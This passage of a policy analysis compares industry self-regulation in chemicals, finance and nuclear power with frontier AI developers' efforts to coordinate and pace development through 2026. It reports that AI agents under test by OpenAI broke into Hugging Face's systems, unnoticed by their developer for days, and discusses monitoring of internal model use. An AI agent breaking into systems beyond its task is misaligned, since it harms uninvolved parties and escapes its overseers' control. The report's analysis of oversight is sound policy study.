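The US chemical industry also lost the public's trust, with favorable opinion of it falling from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Its trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care program in October 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. The association later had about 180 members.

The program listed more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets. It required members to keep reducing waste, for example, but a company could have satisfied this rule by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year, and nobody outside checked their assessments. When King and Lenox studied the program, the association had never expelled a company for ignoring it.

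King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members became cleaner than other chemical companies. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of these firms were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

Pounds of pollution would have been a poor measure because some chemicals are far more poisonous than others. King and Lenox therefore calculated a facility's total emissions as

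$$E=\sum_c \frac{e_c}{q_c},$$

where $e_c$ is the number of pounds of chemical $c$ that the facility released in a year, and $q_c$ is the size of an accidental spill that companies must report to the government. This limit is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each year and line of business, they then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit, and scored every facility by how far it was above or below that amount. A company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by their size.

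Companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same industry, and afterwards they improved more slowly than nonmembers. The difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but this test was weak because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study. No version of the analysis showed that membership made companies cleaner. Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully, but this would not easily explain why their improvement did not speed up.

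The program probably wasn't a success, since nonmembers improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept to roughly their old pace. But the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the study, so a trade association that published only its members' progress could have made the program look successful.

Yet Barnett and King found that Responsible Care protected the industry's reputation. After it began, an accident at a member company did less damage to the share prices of other chemical firms. Barnett and King did not measure communication directly, but they suspect that outreach explains the effect, because members gave thousands of plant tours, advertised heavily and coordinated their response to emergencies. The protection extended to nonmembers, so it was a public good. The firms most likely to join were large, well known and focused on chemicals,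 as Olson's argument would predict.

King and Lenox think the program did little for the environment because the industry organized to protect its reputation rather than to reduce pollution. Fishers who take too many fish will catch fewer later even if nobody objects, but a chemical company suffers from its pollution only if people notice and object. It can therefore protect itself by changing public opinion without polluting less.

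### Adding outside certification

From 2005, Responsible Care required members to have their compliance certified by a third party. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 plants before and after this change and found no discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined the frequency and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and also found no statistically significant effect. Because accidents are rare, Li, Khanna and Vidovic could have missed a small benefit, but a large one should have shown up in at least one of the two studies.

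A likely reason is that the certifiers checked procedures, and a plant can have excellent procedures without reducing its emissions. The American Chemistry Council's *Management System Certification* explains that companies prove that their policies and procedures meet a technical specification and three codes of practice.

### How FINRA gets its power

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body for AI. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026). FINRA is a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. It writes rules for them, inspects their books and punishes violations, and the firms pay for most of this through fees.

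FINRA's power comes from federal law. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, and FINRA's predecessor registered in 1939. With narrow exceptions, a firm that trades securities for the public must belong to such an association, and FINRA is the only one open to brokers in general. A brokerage that FINRA expels therefore usually has to close, whereas a chemical company that left Responsible Care could keep making chemicals.

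The SEC also limits what FINRA can do. FINRA has to file its proposed rules with the SEC. Most of them need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can change existing rules. Brokers can appeal penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. FINRA's board also has more representatives of the public than of the industry.

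This makes FINRA similar to the groundwater agreements near Los Angeles, where the users paid for monitoring and a court held the holdouts to the terms. But a legal mandate doesn't guarantee good oversight. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, partly because he ran it through an investment advisory business outside their jurisdiction. An AI standards body with authority only over released models could similarly miss a dangerous model that a developer used internally.

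### Why some industries did better than others

The three programs differed in several ways at once.

| | INPO (2011) | Responsible Care (1990s) | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 26 utilities | up to about 180 companies | more than 3,000 firms |
| Can a firm stay in business outside it? | Only with equivalent oversight, or it risks its insurance | Yes | Rarely |
| Do members compete for customers? | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
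| Who inspects? | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Nobody outside the company | FINRA staff |
| Who can punish? | INPO, the insurer and the NRC | The association, by expulsion | FINRA, under the SEC |

INPO had the fewest members and probably the best results, but small numbers can't be the whole explanation. In 2004 the SEC let a handful of large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. Four years later, after Bear Stearns and others had badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices, the SEC's chairman called the program "fundamentally flawed" and ended it. There were about as many of these banks as there are frontier AI developers. But they had no organization like INPO to compare their risks, so their failure is weaker evidence against having a few companies check one another than against trusting them to check themselves.

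Entry into nuclear power was also unusually easy to control. Running a reactor in the United States requires a federal license, and the industry hardly grew for decades after Three Mile Island. INPO rarely had to persuade newcomers to accept its rules, and none could gain customers by ignoring them.

The biggest difference between the nuclear industry and AI is competition. When INPO was founded, most utilities served their own regions at prices set by regulators, so a utility in Pennsylvania lost no customers by teaching one in Ohio to run a safer plant. Safer plants also tend to have fewer unplanned shutdowns, which saves their owners money. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and a pacing agreement would limit how fast those products improve. INPO never asked its members to give up anything comparable. AI developers would probably find it easier to share ways of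 preventing cyberattacks or accidents than to agree on a slower pace.

Competition also makes inspection by rivals harder. The oil spill commission supported creating a body like INPO for offshore drilling but warned that companies might not want competitors to see their technology. Nuclear plants used a small number of known designs at fixed sites, whereas oil companies were constantly introducing new equipment. Oil companies also wanted assurance that working together on safety would not lead to antitrust claims. An AI developer would have even more to lose if a visiting engineer from a rival learned how it trained its best model. Permanent inspectors who would not return to jobs at a rival would reduce this risk, but they would be expensive to hire. INPO matched industry salaries and had a budget of $99 million in 2010. Half a dozen AI companies could afford a budget of that size.

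The oil industry also shows why a standards body shouldn't double as a lobbying group. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for drilling and represented the companies in Washington. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had increasingly become the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could already meet. The federal government copied many of them into its own regulations, so the federal rules were weak too. A law that simply adopted an AI standards body's rules could have the same result.

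Summarizing the research later in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King says that effective programs discipline members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation. They also tend to have impartial checks on compliance and a forum for changing the rules. The disappointing results of certification in Responsible Care suggest that outside checks achieve little unless they measure the harm itself and a bad result has consequences.

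### Should AI companies copy the nuclear industry?

Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organizational disasters at the University of Bath, argues in the Live Science article that AI companies should regulate themselves. He says they have become hostages of one another, as the nuclear utilities were in 1979. Public support for nuclear energy fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, and he expects that a serious AI accident would damage every developer in a similar way. He wants the companies to evaluate one another's models before release, share safety information securely, agree on capabilities that none of them will build, and let independent auditors check compliance. The government would enforce the rules if the companies failed to.

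Bhardwaj concedes that algorithms are harder to count than nuclear material and that model weights are easier to hide than a reactor. He also accepts that companies could use safety as an excuse to form a cartel, slow rivals or fend off binding regulation. In his view, private coordination works only within a wider system of transparency, verification and public authority.

The record of these industries supports him on public authority, but the nuclear case is poor evidence for transparency. INPO kept its grades from the public and removed plant names when it shared lessons across the industry, which probably made utilities more willing to admit mistakes. AI developers may want the same privacy. The public would then depend on a regulator that could see the results and act on them, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom. But training a frontier model in the United States, unlike operating a reactor,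 doesn't require a federal license.

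## How frontier AI developers compare with Ostrom's groups

In the mountain villages Ostrom studied, villagers knew which households had the right to graze cows on the common meadow. No license or membership list determines who counts as a frontier AI developer, so the size of the group depends on how we define the term.

### Counting the developers

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 when it came out in March 2023. The highest score on 1 September 2026 was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

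Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have held the top score since GPT-4, and each held it at some point in the year before September 2026. By that measure, there are three frontier developers.

The number of frontier developers is less clear if it includes companies close behind the leaders. This table lists each developer's best model in Epoch AI's data. The delay is the time from when any company first released a model that scored at least as high to when the developer released the listed model.

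| Developer | Best model by 1 September 2026 | Score | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 4.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6.2 |
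| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 5.9 |

Under a strict four-month limit, only Anthropic and OpenAI qualify, and Moonshot misses by less than two weeks. But all eight developers are within 8 points of the top. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, which corresponded to an average delay of four months. Most of these scores could be off by 2 or 3 points in either direction, so such fine distinctions shouldn't count for much. Google DeepMind's position also depends on a model from its smaller Flash line, and the company may have a stronger unreleased model.

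The group is much bigger if it includes everyone who trains large models. Thirteen developers have a 2026 model in the data. They are the eight above, the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the French company Mistral, and the American companies Nvidia and Thinking Machines. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker missing from the data, is the 14th. Stanford's transparency index covers five more: Amazon, IBM, AI21, Writer and Midjourney.

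Even 19 is fewer than the 32 parties in the Raymond Basin. But the difference between three and 14 matters a lot if breaches are hard to detect. In the repeated game with equal firms and a discount factor of 0.95, three firms could keep a rule even if breaches took seven periods to detect. Eight firms would need to detect them within two periods, and 14 firms within one.

The larger groups also span more countries. American companies own all three recent leaders, but three of the eight developers in the table and six of the 14 are Chinese.

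### Who leads, and for how long

From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models in turn took the top score and kept it for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. Many replaced a model from the same company. The leading company changed nine times by 1 September 2026, though some of these changes were too small to be statistically significant. After first losing the lead in February 2024, OpenAI regained it repeatedly and held it for about 73 percent of the time. Anthropic held it for 23 percent. Google DeepMind led twice, for 16 days and 23 days.

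These short leads favor a pacing agreement, because a company gains less by cheating when rivals catch up within months, as they usually have so far. But the scores cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company could have a longer lead internally.

The companies ranked below the three leaders have changed much more than the leaders have. Epoch AI's data include 16 developers of models from 2023, and only seven of them also have a model from 2026. Some of the others, such as Microsoft, still build models, so a missing score does not prove that a company has quit. Even so, turnover is far higher than in the mountain villages Ostrom studied.

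Newcomers have also moved up quickly. Moonshot first appeared in July 2025, about 7 points behind the leader. A year later it was about 5 points behind, though the leader had improved by 15. Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2025, released its first models in July 2026, and the better one scored about as high as OpenAI's best model of the previous autumn. In September, SiliconANGLE reported Xiaomi's claim that its newest model beat both Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on another combined index.

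Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend on the test. Epoch AI's newer estimate of the average delay is four months, compared with three in an earlier one. On a different index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The delay is longer for hacking, one of the abilities that worry people most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026. Scores on public tests may overstate some models' abilities, because developers can train for those tests.

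These delays limit how long a few leaders could slow AI on their own. The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year. If the leaders stopped and a developer 8 points behind kept improving at that rate, it would catch up in about seven months. It might need longer if it had been learning from the leaders' new models. Anthropic has delayed starting its next model by at least six weeks, which is already about a third of the average four-month lead over open-weight models.

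A pacing agreement among the leaders could still help during those months, for example by giving safety researchers time to fix a dangerous flaw. But once a capable open-weight model is public, nobody can withdraw the downloaded copies, and outsiders would have the capability whatever the leaders agreed.

### The price of catching up

Training the first model at a new level of capability takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 24 times as many calculations to train Grok 4 in 2025 as OpenAI used for GPT-4 two years earlier. Few companies can pay for increases like that, which helps explain why only three have held the top score.

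Matching an existing model takes much less computing power than developing the original. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025, five months after Grok 4, and scored almost as high. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used less than a hundredth of the computing power used for Grok 4. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after its release, with about an eleventh of the computing power.

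These ratios are rough. Epoch AI labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the ratios cover only the computing power used to train the finished models, not failed experiments, salaries or data. But even if the estimate for Grok 4 were ten times too high, DeepSeek would have needed less than a tenth as much computing power as Grok 4 did.

Followers save money partly because they know that an approach works before they pay for it. They can also read published research, build on open-weight models, and hire people who worked on the original. Some also use distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of a stronger one. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI distills OpenAI's models, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report cited in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

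Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so leading developers can make it harder by releasing their best models to fewer customers. But this reduces their revenue and does nothing about methods that have already spread, so they have no reliable way to keep newcomers from learning how to train strong models.

Newcomers can also compete for the leading companies' customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A developer that slowed down could therefore lose business to companies outside the agreement well before any of them had the top-scoring model.

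### What rivals can observe

Developers can test one another's models on the day they come out and see what they cost to use. Satellite images, building permits and power contracts for data centers also show roughly how much computing power a company is adding, but not whether the company is using it to train a stronger model or to serve existing customers.

People who change jobs carry some of the missing information. California law voids most contracts that bar engineers from joining a competitor, and moves among the companies there are common. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Meta recruited many researchers from its rivals in 2025. New hires cannot legally share trade secrets, but they probably give their employers a good sense of how aggressively a rival is developing its models. Such secondhand information is much weaker evidence than seeing a neighbor open his gate at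 the canal. A company that heard about a breach this way might be unable to prove it to anyone else.

Companies publish little of the information needed to check compliance with a pacing agreement. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering areas such as training data, the model itself and how people use it. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Stricter criteria and the addition of low-scoring companies caused part of the fall, so it probably overstates how much more secretive the industry became. But only 30 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 percent in 2024.

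Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design. Alibaba and DeepSeek published their models' weights but scored only 26 and 32, because outsiders can learn little from a finished model about how the company trained it. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model. Stanford University (2025) attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency, not to industry-wide incentives.

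The Future of Life Institute gives the leaders better marks for sharing information: B+ for Anthropic and B− for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta got a D+, and the other five companies got a D or D−. The grades are based partly on whether a company warns the public about extreme risks, signs voluntary commitments and supports safety laws, all of which it can do without telling rivals what it is training.

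Outsiders find it even harder to observe what companies do with new models before release. Of the nine companies, only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. An auditor who arrived at release would have missed the time when employees were already using the model to build its successor, possibly with the model doing some of that work on its own. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests.

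### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, gives some idea of how long it takes to discover a problem. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed accounts on 26 August.

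The victim reported the attack four days before the developer connected it to its own agents. The developer made that connection nine days after the attack began, and outsiders waited more than six weeks for the detailed accounts.

A group that always learned of breaches within nine days could probably enforce a pacing agreement, because training a model takes months. But the delay at Hugging Face is closer to a best case than a typical one, because that attack had a victim with good reason to investigate and speak up. If a developer secretly trained a stronger model than the rules allowed, nobody outside the company would have a break-in or a loss of data to notice.

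OpenAI also did not know at first what its agents had done. Ostrom's farmers could deceive the guards, but they knew whether they had taken water. An AI developer could break a rule without realizing it and report in good faith that it had complied. Monitors would therefore need records of what the models did, as well as honest answers from the people in charge.

### Who would gain or lose from a slower pace

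OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI for nearly all their revenue. A serious accident that turned the public against AI could destroy either company, so both have a strong reason to be careful. But slower AI development would cost them more than it would cost Google, Meta or Alibaba, which have income from advertising or online shopping. These larger companies could support a pause more easily, or use it to catch up.

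Nvidia trains its own models but earns most of its money by selling chips to other developers. It benefits from the race whoever wins, and a limit on computing power would directly cut its sales.

Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would gain time to catch up if the leaders alone slowed down. If they faced the same limits, they would lose the chance to overtake the leaders and might stay a few months behind for as long as the agreement lasted. Companies that publish their weights also couldn't comply with a rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, though companies that keep their weights private could. The West Basin's coastal and inland pumpers were similarly divided.

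Many of the companies own stakes in one another. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. Google and Amazon have invested billions in Anthropic, Nvidia has invested in several of its largest customers, and Alibaba owns part of Moonshot. An investor has less to gain by ruining a company it partly owns. Google held 14 percent of Anthropic, according to court filings in 2025. In the repeated game with three equal firms, a 14 percent stake in one rival would raise the investor's share of the profit from 33 to 38 percent. If breaches came to light after one period, the lowest discount factor at which the investor would comply would fall from 0.67 to 0.62. Such stakes would help modestly, but they could also make it easier for the companies to keep prices high.

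### Agreement on the danger, and trust

The heads of the leading AI companies have often warned of extreme risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25 percent, according to the Future of Life Institute. But Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calls such warnings "distraction tactics", and the leaders of China's Alibaba rarely discuss them. The head of Z.ai, also a Chinese company, has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe, so opinions do not divide neatly by country.

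Even developers who worry about the same danger may not expect to deal with one another for long. Amodei has said he is 90 to 95 percent sure that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years. Governments can also abruptly change the conditions developers work under. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its release, citing national security.

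Companies have damaged trust by changing their own safety rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when danger approached. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) warns that this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers object that companies don't have to apply their safety frameworks strictly if competitors don't, which the reviewers think encourages a race to the bottom.

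Conditional cooperation worked for the farmers Ostrom studied because they could check on one another. A developer that cannot observe its rivals' internal work has to guess whether they are complying, and one that wants to go faster can easily assume they are cheating. The companies' promises to admit outside evaluators could reduce this problem if the evaluators are allowed to report breaches to the other companies.

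Frequent contact may help somewhat. Many employees of the American companies live around San Francisco and know one another from earlier jobs. They have far fewer such ties to employees of the Chinese companies, which make up a growing part of the competition.

### People outside the companies

Even if all 14 companies and their parent companies together employed a million people, that would be about one person in 8,000 worldwide, so nearly everyone at risk is an outsider. Employees and investors at least receive salaries and profits in return for the risk.

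Smaller harms already fall on outsiders who have no vote on the developers' safety rules. Hugging Face, for example, did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test. Families have also sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged their relatives to kill themselves.

### The conditions side by side

The developers resemble Ostrom's groups most in size, the trait she considered least important, and less in how similar their interests are and how easy it is to check compliance. The table combines her traits with the conditions of Dietz and colleagues and adds the limit she set on harm to outsiders.

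| Condition | Evidence on AI developers in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Members agree that they will suffer without a rule | The leaders of several top companies warn of catastrophe, but Mistral's chief executive dismisses such warnings | Partly met |
| A rule would affect members similarly | AI start-ups, conglomerates, a chip seller and open-weight developers would bear different costs | Not met |
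| Members value the future highly | They have large future profits to lose, but some expect the race to end within years | Partly met |
| Members can check compliance cheaply | Releases and data centers are visible, but internal training and use mostly are not | Not met |
| Members trust one another to reciprocate | Companies say they will match rivals' restraint, but several have weakened their own pledges | Partly met |
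| The group is small | Three recent leaders, eight developers within 8 points of the top, and 14 to 19 in all | Met |
| The group is stable | The same three companies have led since 2023, but newcomers keep arriving behind them | Partly met |
| Conditions change at a moderate rate | The top score rises by about 14 points a year, and a leading model typically keeps its place for seven weeks | Not met |
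| Members meet often and share social ties | Ties are close among American companies but weaker between them and Chinese ones | Partly met |
| Members can keep outsiders away cheaply | Followers can approach the leaders' scores within months, often with much less computing power | Not met |
| Members support monitoring and enforcement | Some companies promise access to outside evaluators, but few submitted transparency reports | Partly met |
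| Members cannot do major harm to outsiders | Most people at risk have no part in making the rules | Not met |

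## What the developers have agreed among themselves, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI developers have made joint safety promises since 2023, so there is evidence of whether this small group organizes itself. The farmers and fishers Ostrom studied knew who had to follow a rule, who checked compliance, what the penalty was for breaking it, and how to change it. Few of the developers' promises specify all four.

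### The first promises

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) notes that tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

The developers made their first joint promises in July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders help test their models before release and to protect the models' weights from theft. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments covered how companies test and release models but did not limit how fast they could build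 new ones.

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent. The scores count only what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose its security measures. The low security scores therefore don't prove that the weights were easy to steal, but they do mean that rivals and the public couldn't tell whether they were.

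Five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety research and common practices. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. A year later the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The forum is probably the clearest case of self-organization in these early years, because the members founded it, pay for it and decide what it does. Unlike the nuclear operators' institute, though, it doesn't inspect or grade its members.

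In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. The signers included Chinese companies such as Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and four more companies joined later.

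However, each company chose its own thresholds and decided for itself whether it had reached them. In 2025, METR found that 12 of the 20 companies that had promised frameworks had published them, and none of the 12 was Chinese. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, then scored those 12 frameworks against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so the companies could have improved a lot by learning from one another.

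One dispute gives an idea of the consequences of a breach. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document about the model weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

### Promises that depend on rivals

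Several companies have written conditional cooperation into their safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of some protections depends on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. Anthropic said in its 2024 policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

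Such clauses are less forgiving than the conditional cooperation in Ostrom's cases. A farmer at Castellón kept to his turn although he knew some of his neighbors stole water, whereas OpenAI's clause can take effect after a single rival's breach.

Suppose one of six companies drops its safeguards, and the other five will tolerate 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 such breaches respectively. The company that tolerates none drops its safeguards too. That makes two breaches, so the company that tolerates only one follows, and soon no company has safeguards. If the least tolerant company had been willing to accept one breach, all five would have kept their safeguards. A small group therefore needs members who tolerate an occasional breach, or a way to get the violator to comply again before the others react.

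Anthropic's policy had also contained a stronger promise, to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, but Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over a competitor. Leads at the frontier have usually been short, so Anthropic would seldom meet that condition.

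Critics could fairly say that the promise lasted only until it became hard to keep. The defense, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, is that a careful company that stops alone gives the lead to a less careful one. Nine months later, Anthropic still delayed its next model, though no published rule required it to.

In June 2026 Anthropic made the opposite kind of conditional offer. In an essay that Felstead quotes, it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls Anthropic the first frontier lab to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic wrote that such a pause would need several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check the others. Somebody would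 also have to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. None of this was in place, so the offer required nothing of Anthropic at the time. But rivals did learn from it that one company would probably accept a joint rule if they could build one.

### Two proposals in July 2026

That July, Demis Hassabis proposed the standards body modeled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes the design. AI companies would fund the body, the US government would back it, and independent experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whatever country it came from and whether or not its weights were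 public. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day, although xAI was the only major frontier lab outside the Frontier Model Forum. Amodei agreed with the direction but wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis expected companies to volunteer partly because being tested would signal that a lab mattered. That prestige might attract an ambitious newcomer, but it would do little to persuade a developer that doesn't want to sell its model in the United States. Hassabis did not explain how the body would get Chinese companies to submit their models.

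*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement, appeared at the end of the month. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but does not commit the signers to anything. It soon had more than 1,200 signatures. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the statement was not purely an employee protest. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders among the signers, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

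The signers disagreed about what they wanted. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, values the statement mainly for creating common knowledge, and would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government steps in. Common knowledge is useful in the models where both pacing and racing are equilibria, because a company needs to believe that its rivals would also prefer to pace. The statement's more than one thousand signatures are some evidence that they would.

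According to The AI Daily Brief, the most common complaint was that the signers were asking the government for something they could do themselves. That complaint is unfair to a junior engineer but stronger against a chief executive, though even he would face the problem of stopping while his competitors continued.

Smaller developers complained instead that Washington was keeping its AI rules private. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies in early August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. A small group can agree faster if it meets in private, but the companies left out may then have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

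### Who matched Amodei's pledge

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, set out three steps. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei wrote that parts of the second would need government support for legal reasons.

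He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. No company promised a delay of that length. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* and Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* report that the replies over the next few days mostly supported the principle.

| Company | On slowing down | On outside evaluators |
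|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed it | Committed itself on 12 September |
| OpenAI | Altman agreed | Altman promised to do the same |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis saw the "right path forward" | Hassabis pointed to his own standards body |
| xAI | Musk wrote "Dario is right" | Musk favored letting rivals review models before release |
| Microsoft | Nadella wanted mechanisms to make it "more than just talk" | Nadella backed independent auditors |

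Only Altman clearly matched the pledge. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither he nor Musk endorsed the whole plan in their replies. Musk also had a business reason to be friendly, since Anthropic was a major customer for his data centers. David Sacks, a technology investor, and others questioned Amodei's motives.

The evaluators were to get desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as Anthropic's internal risk teams, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Amodei wrote that they had begun work by late November. This is the most substantial step in the record toward making monitoring as easy as it was for the resource users Ostrom studied. An evaluator inside the building could notice a secret training run within days, while rivals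 might otherwise not learn of it until a release months later.

But an embedded evaluator mainly checks whether a company is keeping its own promises, which the company can rewrite. In the groundwater basins, the watermaster measured every pumper against a limit that no pumper could change alone. If Anthropic and OpenAI have different rules, evaluators might truthfully report that each is complying with its own while both develop AI faster than either would like.

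### A standards authority for three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to launch the body without government oversight, by the end of the year or in early 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

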